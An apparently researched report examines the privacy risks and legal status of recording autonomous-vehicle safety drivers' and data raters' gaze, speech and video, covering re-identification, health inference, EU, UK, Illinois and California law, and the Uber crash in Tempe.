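### A hundred drivers are easy to search

Re-identification means linking a recording without a name back to the person recorded. An employer already knows who was driving its cars, so re-identification becomes a concern when recordings leave the company. A software supplier, a university or a rival firm might receive them with the names removed.

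Suppose someone has a nameless clip from one of 100 drivers, along with a named sample from each of them. The matcher wrongly accepts 1% of comparisons between different people. The expected number of wrong candidates is

99 × 0.01 ≈ 1

so the search produces the right driver, most of the time, and about one other name. Almost anything else that is known about the clip, such as the city or the hour, will usually settle which of the two it was. Even with an error of 8%, there would be only about eight wrong names, and a second clip from the same driver would shorten the list.

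The same matcher is nearly useless on a large population, because among a million people it would produce about 10,000 wrong names. The searcher would have to set a much stricter threshold, which would also reject more genuine matches. When Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev tried a threshold that would let through only one stranger in 50,000, the matcher rejected 99% of the genuine matches in ordinary gaze data from one eye. They estimate that identification would be no better than chance in a group of around 148,000, and conclude that gaze alone cannot re-identify people in a sufficiently large pool.

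Liebling and Preibusch warned in 2014 that research groups could reveal their participants' identities by releasing "anonymised" gaze data, because the participants are usually few and live near each other. Safety drivers at one depot are a similarly small, local group. Often, someone could identify a driver without software that matches gaze data to people, because the scene video shows the street and the time, and the staff rota shows who was driving there.

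Raters are harder to identify from a recording, because a search among 5,000 of them at a 1% false-match rate gives about 50 wrong names. But their normal work produces data suitable for identifying them. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) describes an earlier system, by Eberz and colleagues, that used 20 features of eye movement to tell people apart while they read, wrote, browsed the web and watched videos at a desktop computer.

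The main obstacle for an outsider is getting the named samples, because few people have left a gaze recording under their own name. This may change as more headsets and cars track the eyes. The public files of GazeBaseVR contain no names, but they include the students' own answers about their physical and mental health and their use of drugs and alcohol. The students consented to the release. If one of them later became a safety driver, an employer with recordings of that driver's gaze could in principle search the dataset for a match and read the answers. At a 1% false-match rate, the search would also turn up about four other people, and the years between recordings and the change of equipment would make it less reliable. The employer might therefore mistake a stranger's answers for the driver's.

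### Health and bodily state

Moving the eyes involves many parts of the brain, so a wide range of illnesses and substances can disturb eye movements. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger et al., 2020) reviews the research on this and on many other kinds of personal information that gaze can reveal. It is the review that later papers usually cite.

Tiredness is the most relevant bodily state for a safety driver. Sleepy people blink for longer, their eyelids droop and their eyes move more slowly. Researchers have been estimating sleepiness from such signs for more than two decades, and driver state monitoring depends on some of them. Most of the signs appear in the eye images, so a company that keeps only gaze points would lose some of them. A company has good reason to check whether a driver is falling asleep at the wheel, but a year of such records would also show which drivers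 are always exhausted on Mondays or started to be exhausted in March. The cause could be a new baby, a second job, a medicine or an illness, and none of these is obviously the employer's business.

Alcohol makes the eye's jumps slower and less accurate, affects the pupils, and makes it harder to follow a moving object smoothly. Kröger and colleagues cite experiments that distinguished drug-impaired people from sober ones with high accuracy, and others that found certain effects even at doses too small to intoxicate. For alcohol, however, employers can already use a breath test, which measures the substance itself. Recording gaze would mainly add a check that runs all day without anyone having to ask the driver.

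The review also covers neurological conditions such as Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis and concussion. It covers developmental conditions such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and mental illnesses such as depression and schizophrenia. All of these can change how people move their eyes or what they pay attention to. In one study it cites, patterns of attention predicted people's depression scores more than two years later. If that held up outside the laboratory, a recording could reveal something the person does not know yet.

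The review is much more useful for learning what researchers have tried than for judging how well the methods work. It often describes a method as accurate but gives few sample sizes or error rates. Kröger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested many of the methods only under controlled laboratory conditions. They also note that the same reaction can have different causes. A pupil may widen because of pain, anger, interest, a noise or a change in the light, and a driver passing under a bridge in heavy traffic could experience several of these at once.

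### From the laboratory to the workplace

Even a good laboratory result would not show that an employer could use the method on its staff. In a typical experiment, a program has to distinguish diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers, often in roughly equal numbers. In a workforce, few people have the condition, and those who do are likely to have a milder form, since they are still working.

A hypothetical test correctly flags 85% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of those who do not (its specificity). If an employer ran it on 1,000 workers, 20 of whom (2%) had the condition, it would flag 17 of those 20, but also 147 (15%) of the other 980. Only 17 of the 164 flagged workers, about 10%, would have the condition.

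The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

where p is the share of people who have the condition. The table shows what happens to the same test as p falls.

| Share who have the condition | Correct flags per 1,000 people | False flags per 1,000 people | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a typical experiment) | 425 | 75 | 85% |
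| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 149 | 3% |

If 2% of people have the condition, the test would have to clear more than 98% of healthy people for half of its flags to be correct. That would be hard to achieve because sunlight and coffee also affect the measurement.

Retesting the same people would correct only random mistakes. A healthy worker would rarely fail twice by chance, but someone whose eyes naturally move slowly will probably fail every time, and the repeated failures will look like confirmation. Testing for more conditions raises the chance of a false flag. If a healthy worker takes tests for five unrelated conditions, each with a 15% chance of a false flag, the worker has a 56% chance of failing at least one.

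A false flag can make a driver lose shifts while a doctor investigates, and can leave the manager with lasting doubts. A correct flag can also do harm if it reveals a condition that doesn't affect the job and that the worker had chosen not to mention, or if the worker first learns of a condition from the employer. Some correct flags would help, because a driver with an undiagnosed neurological illness may endanger pedestrians and may benefit from an early diagnosis. But the employer would get 147 false flags along with the 17 correct ones, and could not tell from the test which were correct.

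Other companies may also want the results. Liebling and Preibusch imagined a car that warns a tired driver and also reports the tiredness to an insurer. Nine years later, *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) listed insurance among the uses of driver gaze and suggested that it could make premiums more personal and fairer. Drivers whom the system wrongly marks as inattentive or correctly marks as ill are unlikely to find such premiums fairer.

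### What a voice gives away

Voices identify people more easily than eye movements do. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that recognise people by their gaze, voice, typing or walk. On a public collection of 1,251 speakers, the better of two voice programs had an equal error rate of 0.9%, compared with 6.7% to 8.8% for gaze programs tested the same way. At that rate, using the voice program to search for a speaker among 100 drivers would produce about one wrong name. Engine and traffic noise in a test car would probably raise the error, but having hours of recordings could lower it.

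Named voice samples are also much easier to get than named gaze samples. Many people have posted a video with their voice in it, and a company has its staff's voicemail greetings and recorded meetings.

Like gaze, a voice can reveal something about a person's health. Anyone can hear a cold or slurred speech, and Parkinson's disease often makes a voice quieter and flatter. If software that checks for such signs has the same error rates as the eye test, and the condition is just as rare, nine out of ten workers it flags will be healthy. A driver who is hoarse from talking to a colleague all day could easily be flagged by mistake.

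An overseer's words may disclose far more than the sound of their voice, and no classifier is needed to interpret them. Suppose a driver explains a late takeover by saying, "I didn't see him in time, my eyes have been bad since I started these tablets." This is the kind of reason engineers hope to record. It also reveals information about the driver's health and contains an admission that could matter after an accident, and deleting the sensitive part would delete the explanation too.

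Most of the audio recorded in a car explains nothing about the driving. In the illustrative budget, 100 drivers record 150,000 hours a year and intervene 150,000 times. If a driver takes ten seconds to explain each intervention, the explanations total 417 hours, or 0.3% of the audio. The rest is whatever people say during a six-hour shift. When two people share a test car, this may include complaints about a manager, plans to look for another job and discussions about joining a union.

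Cost used to protect such conversations, because nobody would pay €4.5 million to have people listen to a year's audio. Speech recognition software can now turn the audio into text, which a manager can search in a few seconds for the word "union" or their own name. Nobody has to plan this when the recording starts, because the engineers need the transcripts anyway and anyone with access can search them later.

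The microphone also records people who never agreed to it, such as a passenger, a husband on speakerphone, or family in the next room when a rater works from home. In *From Gaze to Data*, Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem about the forward-facing cameras on eye-tracking glasses, which film everyone in front of the wearer. They add that people may consent to tracking once and then forget they are still being tracked. A driver who is careful about what they say on the first day will probably have stopped thinking about the microphone by the second month.

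### What the streams reveal together

Gaze points alone may show who the driver is or how tired they are. With scene video, they also show that the driver looked at a particular woman at the bus stop for two seconds, read a political poster, or glanced at the same betting shop every time the route passed it. Liebling and Preibusch concluded that gaze combined with a record of what was on display can reveal political, sexual and cultural preferences.

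Some raters judge sexual, violent or political material, and recording their gaze would give their employer a record of how long each person looked at each item. A long look could mean interest, disgust or just a difficult question in the guidelines, and the recording would not show which.

Recording speech as well as gaze lets a manager check what workers say they saw against the gaze record. Suppose a driver says after a collision, "I saw the cyclist," but the record shows no fixation on the cyclist. This is poor evidence that the driver is lying. The driver may have noticed the cyclist without looking straight at them, or the glasses' usual error could have put the gaze point beside the cyclist. A manager might still take the record as proof, and the driver would have trouble explaining the mismatch in a disciplinary hearing while the video shows the gaze point missing the cyclist.

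Several streams together also identify people better than one. If a gaze matcher and a voice matcher each wrongly accept 1% of strangers, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of strangers will pass both. A search would then return, on average, one wrong name per 10,000 people instead of one per 100, although requiring both matches would also miss the right person more often. Hiding one stream may not be enough to prevent identification. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) cites research on virtual reality in which protecting only some of the sensor data could leave people identifiable from the rest.

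If one stream of a recording identifies someone, everything in the other streams can be linked to that person. A recording with a blurred face and no staff number may still include the driver's voice, and anyone who recognises it also learns how tired the driver was and what they were looking at. Abdrabou and colleagues say that combining gaze with voice, faces or heart rate can produce highly detailed personal profiles.

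### Can gaze really reveal all that?

Papers on the privacy of eye tracking tend to include long lists of what gaze may reveal. Liebling and Preibusch's table includes age, gender, race, emotion, sexual preference, body mass index, hormonal cycle, health and attention to a task. Kröger and colleagues add personality, drug habits, fears and skills, and Abdrabou and colleagues add passwords. Each item has at least one study behind it, but the strength of the evidence varies more than the lists suggest.

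Gender is a useful check because it is one of the easiest traits to test. Khan and colleagues tried to predict it from the lists of numbers that identification programs produce. They were right 86% to 95% of the time with voices, and 57% to 78% of the time with gaze, depending on the program and the dataset. The lowest result came from a group of 96 people, 55 of whom were men, so always guessing "man" would have done just as well. These programs were trained to identify people, and one trained to recognise gender might do better. Still, if gaze often gives only a weak hint of someone's gender, claims that it reveals subtler traits such as personality need strong evidence.

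Inferring some of the items on the lists also depends on showing people specially chosen pictures. The studies of body weight that Liebling and Preibusch cite measured how the pupil responds to images of food, and other researchers have used pictures of drugs to look for signs of addiction. Nobody chooses what a safety driver sees on the street for this purpose. An employer could still try to infer body weight or addiction from the driver's responses to restaurant signs and advertisements, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether that would work.

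Citations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Abdrabou and colleagues write that eye movements can help to diagnose neurological disorders, and cite Kröger and colleagues' review and Liebling and Preibusch's paper among their sources for this. Neither includes an experiment on patients. The same claim in three papers may therefore rest on a single set of older laboratory studies.

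The reason to take the lists seriously is that companies could do better than the academics. Kröger and colleagues argue that a large technology firm may have more data, expertise and money than the researchers they reviewed. An employer also holds the records that a program would need to learn from, such as sick leave, accidents and dismissals. An employer with 100 drivers would have too few cases of any one illness to train a reliable program, but a supplier that collects recordings from dozens of employers might have enough.

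An employer is also unlikely to care about most of the traits on the lists, such as a driver's hormonal cycle, but it would like to know who is skilled, who is tired and whose mind is wandering. Abdrabou and colleagues note that researchers have already used gaze to assess driving skill. All three traits are close to what the recordings were meant to capture, so a program that looks for them would be hard to tell apart from the research itself.

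## What does the law allow an employer to record?

Suppose the company with 100 safety drivers wants to store their gaze data, video of their faces and their spoken reasons for intervening, and to train a driving model on these recordings. It tests cars in Munich, London, Chicago and San Francisco, and also has raters who work from home. The legal questions depend on where these people work. In Europe, much depends on what the company does with a recording. In Illinois, the main question is which part of the body the software measures. In much of the rest of the United States, an employer may record most of what happens at work as long as it tells its staff.

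### Munich: when gaze becomes sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person. The company knows from its rota who drove which car, so the GDPR still applies even if the company removes names from the files.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, including health data and some biometric data, which companies may not use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The GDPR defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows unique identification. Eye movements can meet this definition, since software can identify a driver from a few seconds of them. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone, so a gaze path stored to find out why a driver braked is ordinary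 personal data. It becomes sensitive if an engineer later uses matching software to sort unlabelled clips by driver.

The same goes for face video and speech. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, whose software analysed emotions in people's voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also wanted the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

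Health data is sensitive whatever the company's purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the sensitive categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines was health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. On this reading, a driver's remark about new medication is clearly health data, and a chart of how tired each driver was every Monday probably is too. Raw gaze points are harder to classify, because a specialist might find signs of Parkinson's disease in them but the company doesn't plan to look for any.

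Long recordings are also more likely to fall under Article 9. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Six hours of cab audio will usually contain one, because people talk about their health and their union, while a ten-second explanation for braking usually won't.

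### Why employee consent is weak

A consent form signed by the drivers may not make the recording lawful. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely, and a driver who fears losing shifts can't easily say no. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines that employers should not rely on consent for most uses of data at work.

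The Board accepts consent where refusing does the employee no harm. Its example is a film crew in an office, where employees who don't want to appear get an equivalent desk elsewhere. The company could likewise offer drivers who refuse the same routes, hours and pay in a car without the equipment. Drivers who consent could still change their minds later, and the company would then normally have to delete their recordings. It is less clear what the company would have to do about a model it had already trained on them. In a December 2024 opinion, the Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case separately.

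A more realistic legal basis under the GDPR is legitimate interests. The company has to name a lawful interest, such as making its cars safer, and show that it needs the data for this. It must then show that the drivers' interests do not outweigh its own.

Continuous audio recording would probably fail the necessity test. In the illustrative budget, the drivers' explanations made up 0.3% of the audio. A microphone that switches on for a minute after each takeover would catch most of them, so the company would struggle to justify keeping the rest of the audio. In December 2024, France's regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff, which included constant video and sound recording.

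Recording gaze continuously is easier to defend, because the company needs the seconds before an intervention and nobody can predict when one will happen. Even so, the car could hold only the last thirty seconds in memory and overwrite them unless the driver takes over. Ren and colleagues' cars kept thirty seconds on each side of a takeover, which was enough to train on.

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. It forbids these systems to record continuously or share their data with third parties, and requires them to delete the data immediately after processing. The company therefore cannot use the car's existing driver camera for its recordings and would need a separate recorder with its own justification.

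Before recording began, the company would almost certainly have to write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the recording, explains why the company needs it, and sets out the risks to the drivers and the safeguards against them. Under EU guidance, a project with two of nine warning signs usually needs an assessment. This project has at least three, because it monitors people systematically, they are employees with little power to object, and the technology is new. If the safeguards still left a high risk, the company would have to consult the regulator before it started recording.

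In Munich it would also need the agreement of the works council, if the employees have elected one. German law gives works councils a say over technical devices that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

Drivers have less protection once a dispute reaches court. The GDPR restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, so a company that collected gaze data to train a model should not freely use it to discipline drivers. But in June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer could use footage from a visible camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the recording broke data protection law. The employer had accused a worker of leaving the site before a shift he was paid for. A court might likewise admit a gaze record that shows a driver using a phone for twenty minutes.

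Parts of the GDPR may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would narrow the definition of personal data and, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, streamline impact assessments. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they rejected the narrower definition but supported new provisions on training AI models with sensitive data. Such provisions could help this company if they stopped a stray remark about tablets from making a whole recording unusable.

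Parliament had not yet agreed its own position on the Commission's proposal, so the existing GDPR still applies. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the same article in July 2026 but left the emotion ban unchanged.

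The main guide to the ban is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, but they deal with eye tracking directly. Under them, a school may use software to track where students look during an online exam, but it breaks the law if the software also detects anxiety. The guidelines treat cars as workplaces, so the company in Munich could record its drivers' gaze but could not use it to work out who was nervous.

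The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, and the guidelines do not count written text as biometric. If a driver says "that van scared me", the company may use software to detect fear in the transcript, but not in the tremor of the driver's voice. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear how the ban applies to a tool with a different main purpose, such as a transcription program that can also detect emotions.

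Using a driver's gaze to predict when they will brake is a less obvious risk, because it means inferring an intention. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The European Commission reads the ban as covering both, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks intentions seem to fall outside it. If the Commission is right, the company may have to rely on the safety exception. A court might also decide that lawmakers were worried about emotional surveillance and never meant to ban predictions of braking.

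The guidelines and the Future of Privacy Forum also disagree about what counts as biometric data. The AI Act's definition omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow identification. The guidelines use this broader definition and give eye tracking as one example. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under a recital of the AI Act, the term should be read in light of the GDPR. On that reading, many systems that infer emotions but cannot identify anyone would escape the ban.

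Tiredness is a physical state, so the company may use AI to detect it and prevent accidents. Attention is harder to classify. The European Commission would not let a school use emotion recognition to infer whether students are attentive, or an employer use it to measure boredom. It makes an exception where a lack of concentration creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines. The exception plausibly covers a test car in traffic, but it doesn't cover a rater's desk. Even then, the employer may not use the data for any other purpose, including performance reviews and, apparently, training the driving model.

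AI systems that evaluate workers' performance without inferring emotions are legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as providing human oversight and telling workers in advance. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Raters on platforms

Some raters have stronger protection than the drivers, because the EU's Platform Work Directive covers them. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. Many labelling platforms fit this description, but a car company that employs its own drivers in the usual way does not.

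A platform may not use automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. It may not collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. It may not use data to infer someone's health or union membership, or to predict whether workers will organise. It may not identify workers by searching for their biometric data in a database, though it may check that a selfie matches the account holder.

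These bans apply even with consent, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a consent box. It would find it very hard to lawfully keep a microphone on in a rater's kitchen, because the microphone would pick up the family's conversations. It can still record which answer the rater looked at, under the GDPR's ordinary conditions.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that has missed the deadline, workers cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

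### London: similar rules and no emotion ban

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so gaze, face video and speech have much the same legal status there. In October 2023, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers. The ICO discourages employers from relying on consent, asks them to choose the least intrusive method that works, and warns that people expect more privacy at home. In a survey for the ICO, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

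The ICO has also enforced these principles. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. Serco had not shown why ID cards or fobs would not be enough, and it had not offered its staff a clear alternative. The company in London has a better case than Serco, because nothing as simple as an ID card records what a driver was looking at. Its case would weaken if it also used the recordings to check attendance.

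Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. But in October 2022 the ICO warned organisations about emotion analysis and listed gaze tracking among the data such analysis uses. The deputy commissioner said the office had yet to see any emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 may help the company slightly. It confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research, for which the rules on reusing data are looser. The company would still have to show that training its driving model is research that could reasonably be called scientific.

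### Chicago: a short list of body parts

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their biometric identifiers without written notice and a signed release. The identifiers are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry.

The Act's list of biometric identifiers does not include gaze paths, but the equipment that records them may still bring the company under the Act. Many dashboard trackers find the eyes by locating points on the face, and a driver's lawyer would call that a scan of face geometry. Close-up eye images from glasses may count as iris scans. The Act exempts photographs, but in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) a federal judge let people sue over face templates that software had made from their photographs.

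A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can distinguish one speaker from another, so a sound recording alone is not one. Software that only transcribes a driver's words probably doesn't create a voiceprint, but software that labels which of two drivers is speaking might. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge let a customer's claim proceed over a drive-through ordering system that allegedly analysed features such as pitch and volume.

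Truck drivers have sued under the Act over in-cab cameras. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a driver's claim that the company's cameras scanned drivers' faces. Lytx, another camera maker, later agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle drivers' claims. Neither case decided whether a camera breaks the law if it detects distraction without recognising anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that face data must at least be capable of identifying a person. Illinois courts do not have to follow that ruling, and even if they did, a network that locates a driver's pupils might store enough facial detail to identify the driver.

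An amendment in August 2024 reduced the damages an employer could owe under the Act. The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and nobody has to prove harm. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. An employer that scanned 100 drivers once per working day could therefore have owed up to $25 million a year for negligence alone. Under the amendment, each person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. The same 100 drivers would now receive at most $100,000, or $500,000 if the company had been reckless. Voiceprints are a different identifier, so collecting those too could double these amounts.

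The company can avoid most of this with paperwork. It must publish a schedule for deleting the identifiers, tell the drivers what it collects and why, and get their signed consent. The Act lets an employer make signing a condition of the job. A regulator in Munich would treat such a condition as good evidence that the consent was invalid.

The Act also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even with the person's signed consent. A driver could argue that a company profits when it trains a commercial model on face scans. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal judge rejected a similar argument about using face data to improve a product, but that ruling does not bind Illinois courts.

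Texas law covers almost the same identifiers and also requires notice and consent. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, for up to $25,000 per violation.

### San Francisco: notice instead of consent

American privacy laws often exempt data about employees, according to *Video-Based Vehicle Safety Systems* (Gray, Washington and colleagues, 2024), a paper written jointly with Samsara. California's Consumer Privacy Act, however, has fully covered the staff of larger companies since January 2023. These companies must tell their drivers what they record, why, and how long they will keep it, but the Act does not require the drivers' consent. Drivers can ask for a copy of their data, or ask the company to correct or delete it, with some exceptions.

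California defines biometric information more broadly than Illinois does, including behavioural characteristics that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. A gaze path could therefore qualify if the company used it to identify people. Since January 2026, California regulations have also required a risk assessment before certain uses of personal data, such as training a system to recognise emotions or to profile people by their physical characteristics. This rule would probably cover training a model to rate drivers' attention from their faces, but not training one to drive from their gaze.

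Older rules in California's vehicle code permit windscreen-mounted recorders that save a clip only when something triggers them, with no more than thirty seconds before the event and thirty seconds after it. Employers must give drivers free copies on request. Such a recorder would suit a company that wants to record only interventions, but a device that stores the whole shift would have to be mounted elsewhere.

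According to a National Academies digest of surveillance law as of 2017, the state's attorney general concluded in 2014 that an employer may let an outside firm review continuous video of truck drivers for disciplinary purposes without committing a crime, under certain conditions. The firm must act as the employer's agent, work only for the employer's benefit and give the footage to nobody else. A supplier that pools drivers' recordings from several employers to train its own model would not meet those conditions.

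The digest also describes California's constitution as the only one among the states whose privacy right applies to private companies. To win a claim under that right, a driver would have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. That would be difficult if the driver had known about the camera from the first day.

The Americans with Disabilities Act, a federal law, allows an employer to give its staff medical examinations only if they are related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Using software to search gaze recordings for signs of neurological illness could count as a medical examination. The employer would have a stronger argument for testing drivers than for testing raters.

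### Microphones and unions in the United States

Federal law lets a company record a conversation if one participant consents, but several states, including California, require everyone's consent. The National Academies suggest that Washington's law may be the strictest. Even there, it is enough to tell everyone in the conversation clearly that it is being recorded, as long as the recording includes that announcement.

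Recording a driver who is alone in the car and explains a takeover to a microphone they know about raises no legal difficulty. If two drivers chat through a shift, both would have to consent to being recorded in the stricter states. If one of them takes a call on speakerphone, the caller has seen no notice of the recording and in California could sue for $5,000. Having the driver press a button to start recording before giving a reason would avoid most of these problems.

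If the drivers have a union, the company may have to negotiate before it installs recording equipment. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, held that employers must bargain over hidden cameras. A federal appeals court agreed in *Brewers and Maltsters* (2005), after the brewer Anheuser-Busch had secretly filmed an area where employees worked and took breaks, and had dismissed five of them. But an employer only has to bargain until the two sides agree or reach a deadlock.

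Both cases involved hidden cameras, whereas an eye tracker on a dashboard is in plain sight. Oregon's Employment Relations Board went further under state law when the transit agency TriMet began recording its bus operators. It found that an employer significantly affects working conditions when it records "every workplace movement, gesture, and utterance", even during breaks. Of the 72 transit agencies that answered a survey for the National Academies, 63 used video surveillance in the workplace, but only 19 said they had bargained over it.

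Federal policy has since moved in employers' favour. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed to presume that some intrusive electronic monitoring was unlawful, but a successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Union contracts can still set tighter limits than the law does. A contract or consent form would not necessarily keep a recording out of court. In-cab video became evidence in the prosecution of a safety driver after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

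In the table below, "free" means the company only has to tell its drivers, apart from any duty to bargain with a union. "Conditional" means it must do more, such as get a signed release in Illinois or prove necessity in Europe. A question mark means the point is unsettled.

| Recording or use | EU | UK | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze points | Conditional | Conditional | Free, unless the tracker scans the face or iris (?) | Free |
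| Face video | Conditional | Conditional | Free until software measures the face | Free |
| Close-up eye images | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional (?) | Free |
| Spoken reason after a takeover | Conditional | Conditional | Free | Free |
| Continuous cab audio | Barred in most cases (?) | Barred in most cases (?) | Conditional: everyone speaking must know | Conditional: everyone speaking must agree |
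| Identifying drivers by voice | Barred without an Article 9 exception | Barred without a similar exception | Conditional | Conditional |
| Identifying drivers by gaze | Barred without an Article 9 exception | Barred without a similar exception | Free (?) | Conditional |
| Inferring emotions from gaze or voice | Barred, except for medical or safety reasons | Conditional | Conditional (?) | Conditional |
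| Predicting braking from gaze | Conditional (?) | Conditional | Free, unless the tracker scans the face or iris (?) | Free (?) |

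## How do safety drivers and their unions respond to being recorded?

There is little direct evidence on how safety drivers feel about having their gaze and speech recorded. Researchers have asked them about takeover records and blame, and their employers about cameras in the cab. The evidence about unions comes from delivery and truck drivers, who do not supervise an AI system but have argued with their employers over very similar equipment.

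### Who takes the blame

Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 Chinese safety drivers in 2022. The interviews covered the job as a whole, and the records that came up were takeover logs and monitoring data, not eye tracking, but they still show why a safety driver would care what a recording contains. Companies usually judged drivers on mileage, working hours and, most of all, accident rate. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company divided responsibility unfairly.

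At the time, Chinese traffic law did not hold self-driving cars responsible, so the driver was liable even for a violation that the software alone had caused. One driver said the company paid some compensation when this happened, but nobody could restore the points lost on the driver's licence. Most of the drivers had driven for a living before, and a poor record could keep them out of other driving jobs.

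One safety driver explained that if you take over before an accident, you may be responsible because you were involved, and if you don't, you have failed to do your job. Another said that people instinctively grab the wheel just before a crash, which makes it hard to work out later whether they helped cause it.

Gaze data could settle some of these cases in the driver's favour. A driver who braked too late for a cyclist might be able to show that they were watching the road and that the cyclist came out from behind a lorry. In another accident, the data might show that the driver was looking at the dashboard. Drivers have to decide whether to accept the recording before they know whether it would help or harm them.

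Recording drivers' spoken reasons carries a similar risk. One company in the study told its drivers to tolerate more before taking over, so that engineers could see how the car would react, while another told its drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. One driver admitted to sometimes letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity, despite knowing that this was wrong and that the system might record it. If this driver had honestly explained a late takeover, the explanation would have helped the engineers but harmed the driver.

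The drivers may also have been careful about what they told the researchers. Twenty-four of the 26 said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves, and few said their attention ever slipped. Chu and colleagues suggest that regular breaks and unpredictable city traffic may explain this, but they accept that some drivers may not have wanted to admit to neglecting their duties.

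### What the camera recorded in Tempe

An inward-facing camera can show what drivers were doing even if they don't admit it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

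The car carried a fleet-monitoring device with three cameras, one of which faced inward. The device did not track gaze. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the video to time each look away from the road, and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. Vasquez spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The final one began just before the car's radar first picked up Herzberg.

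| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Starts looking down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
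| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts steering |

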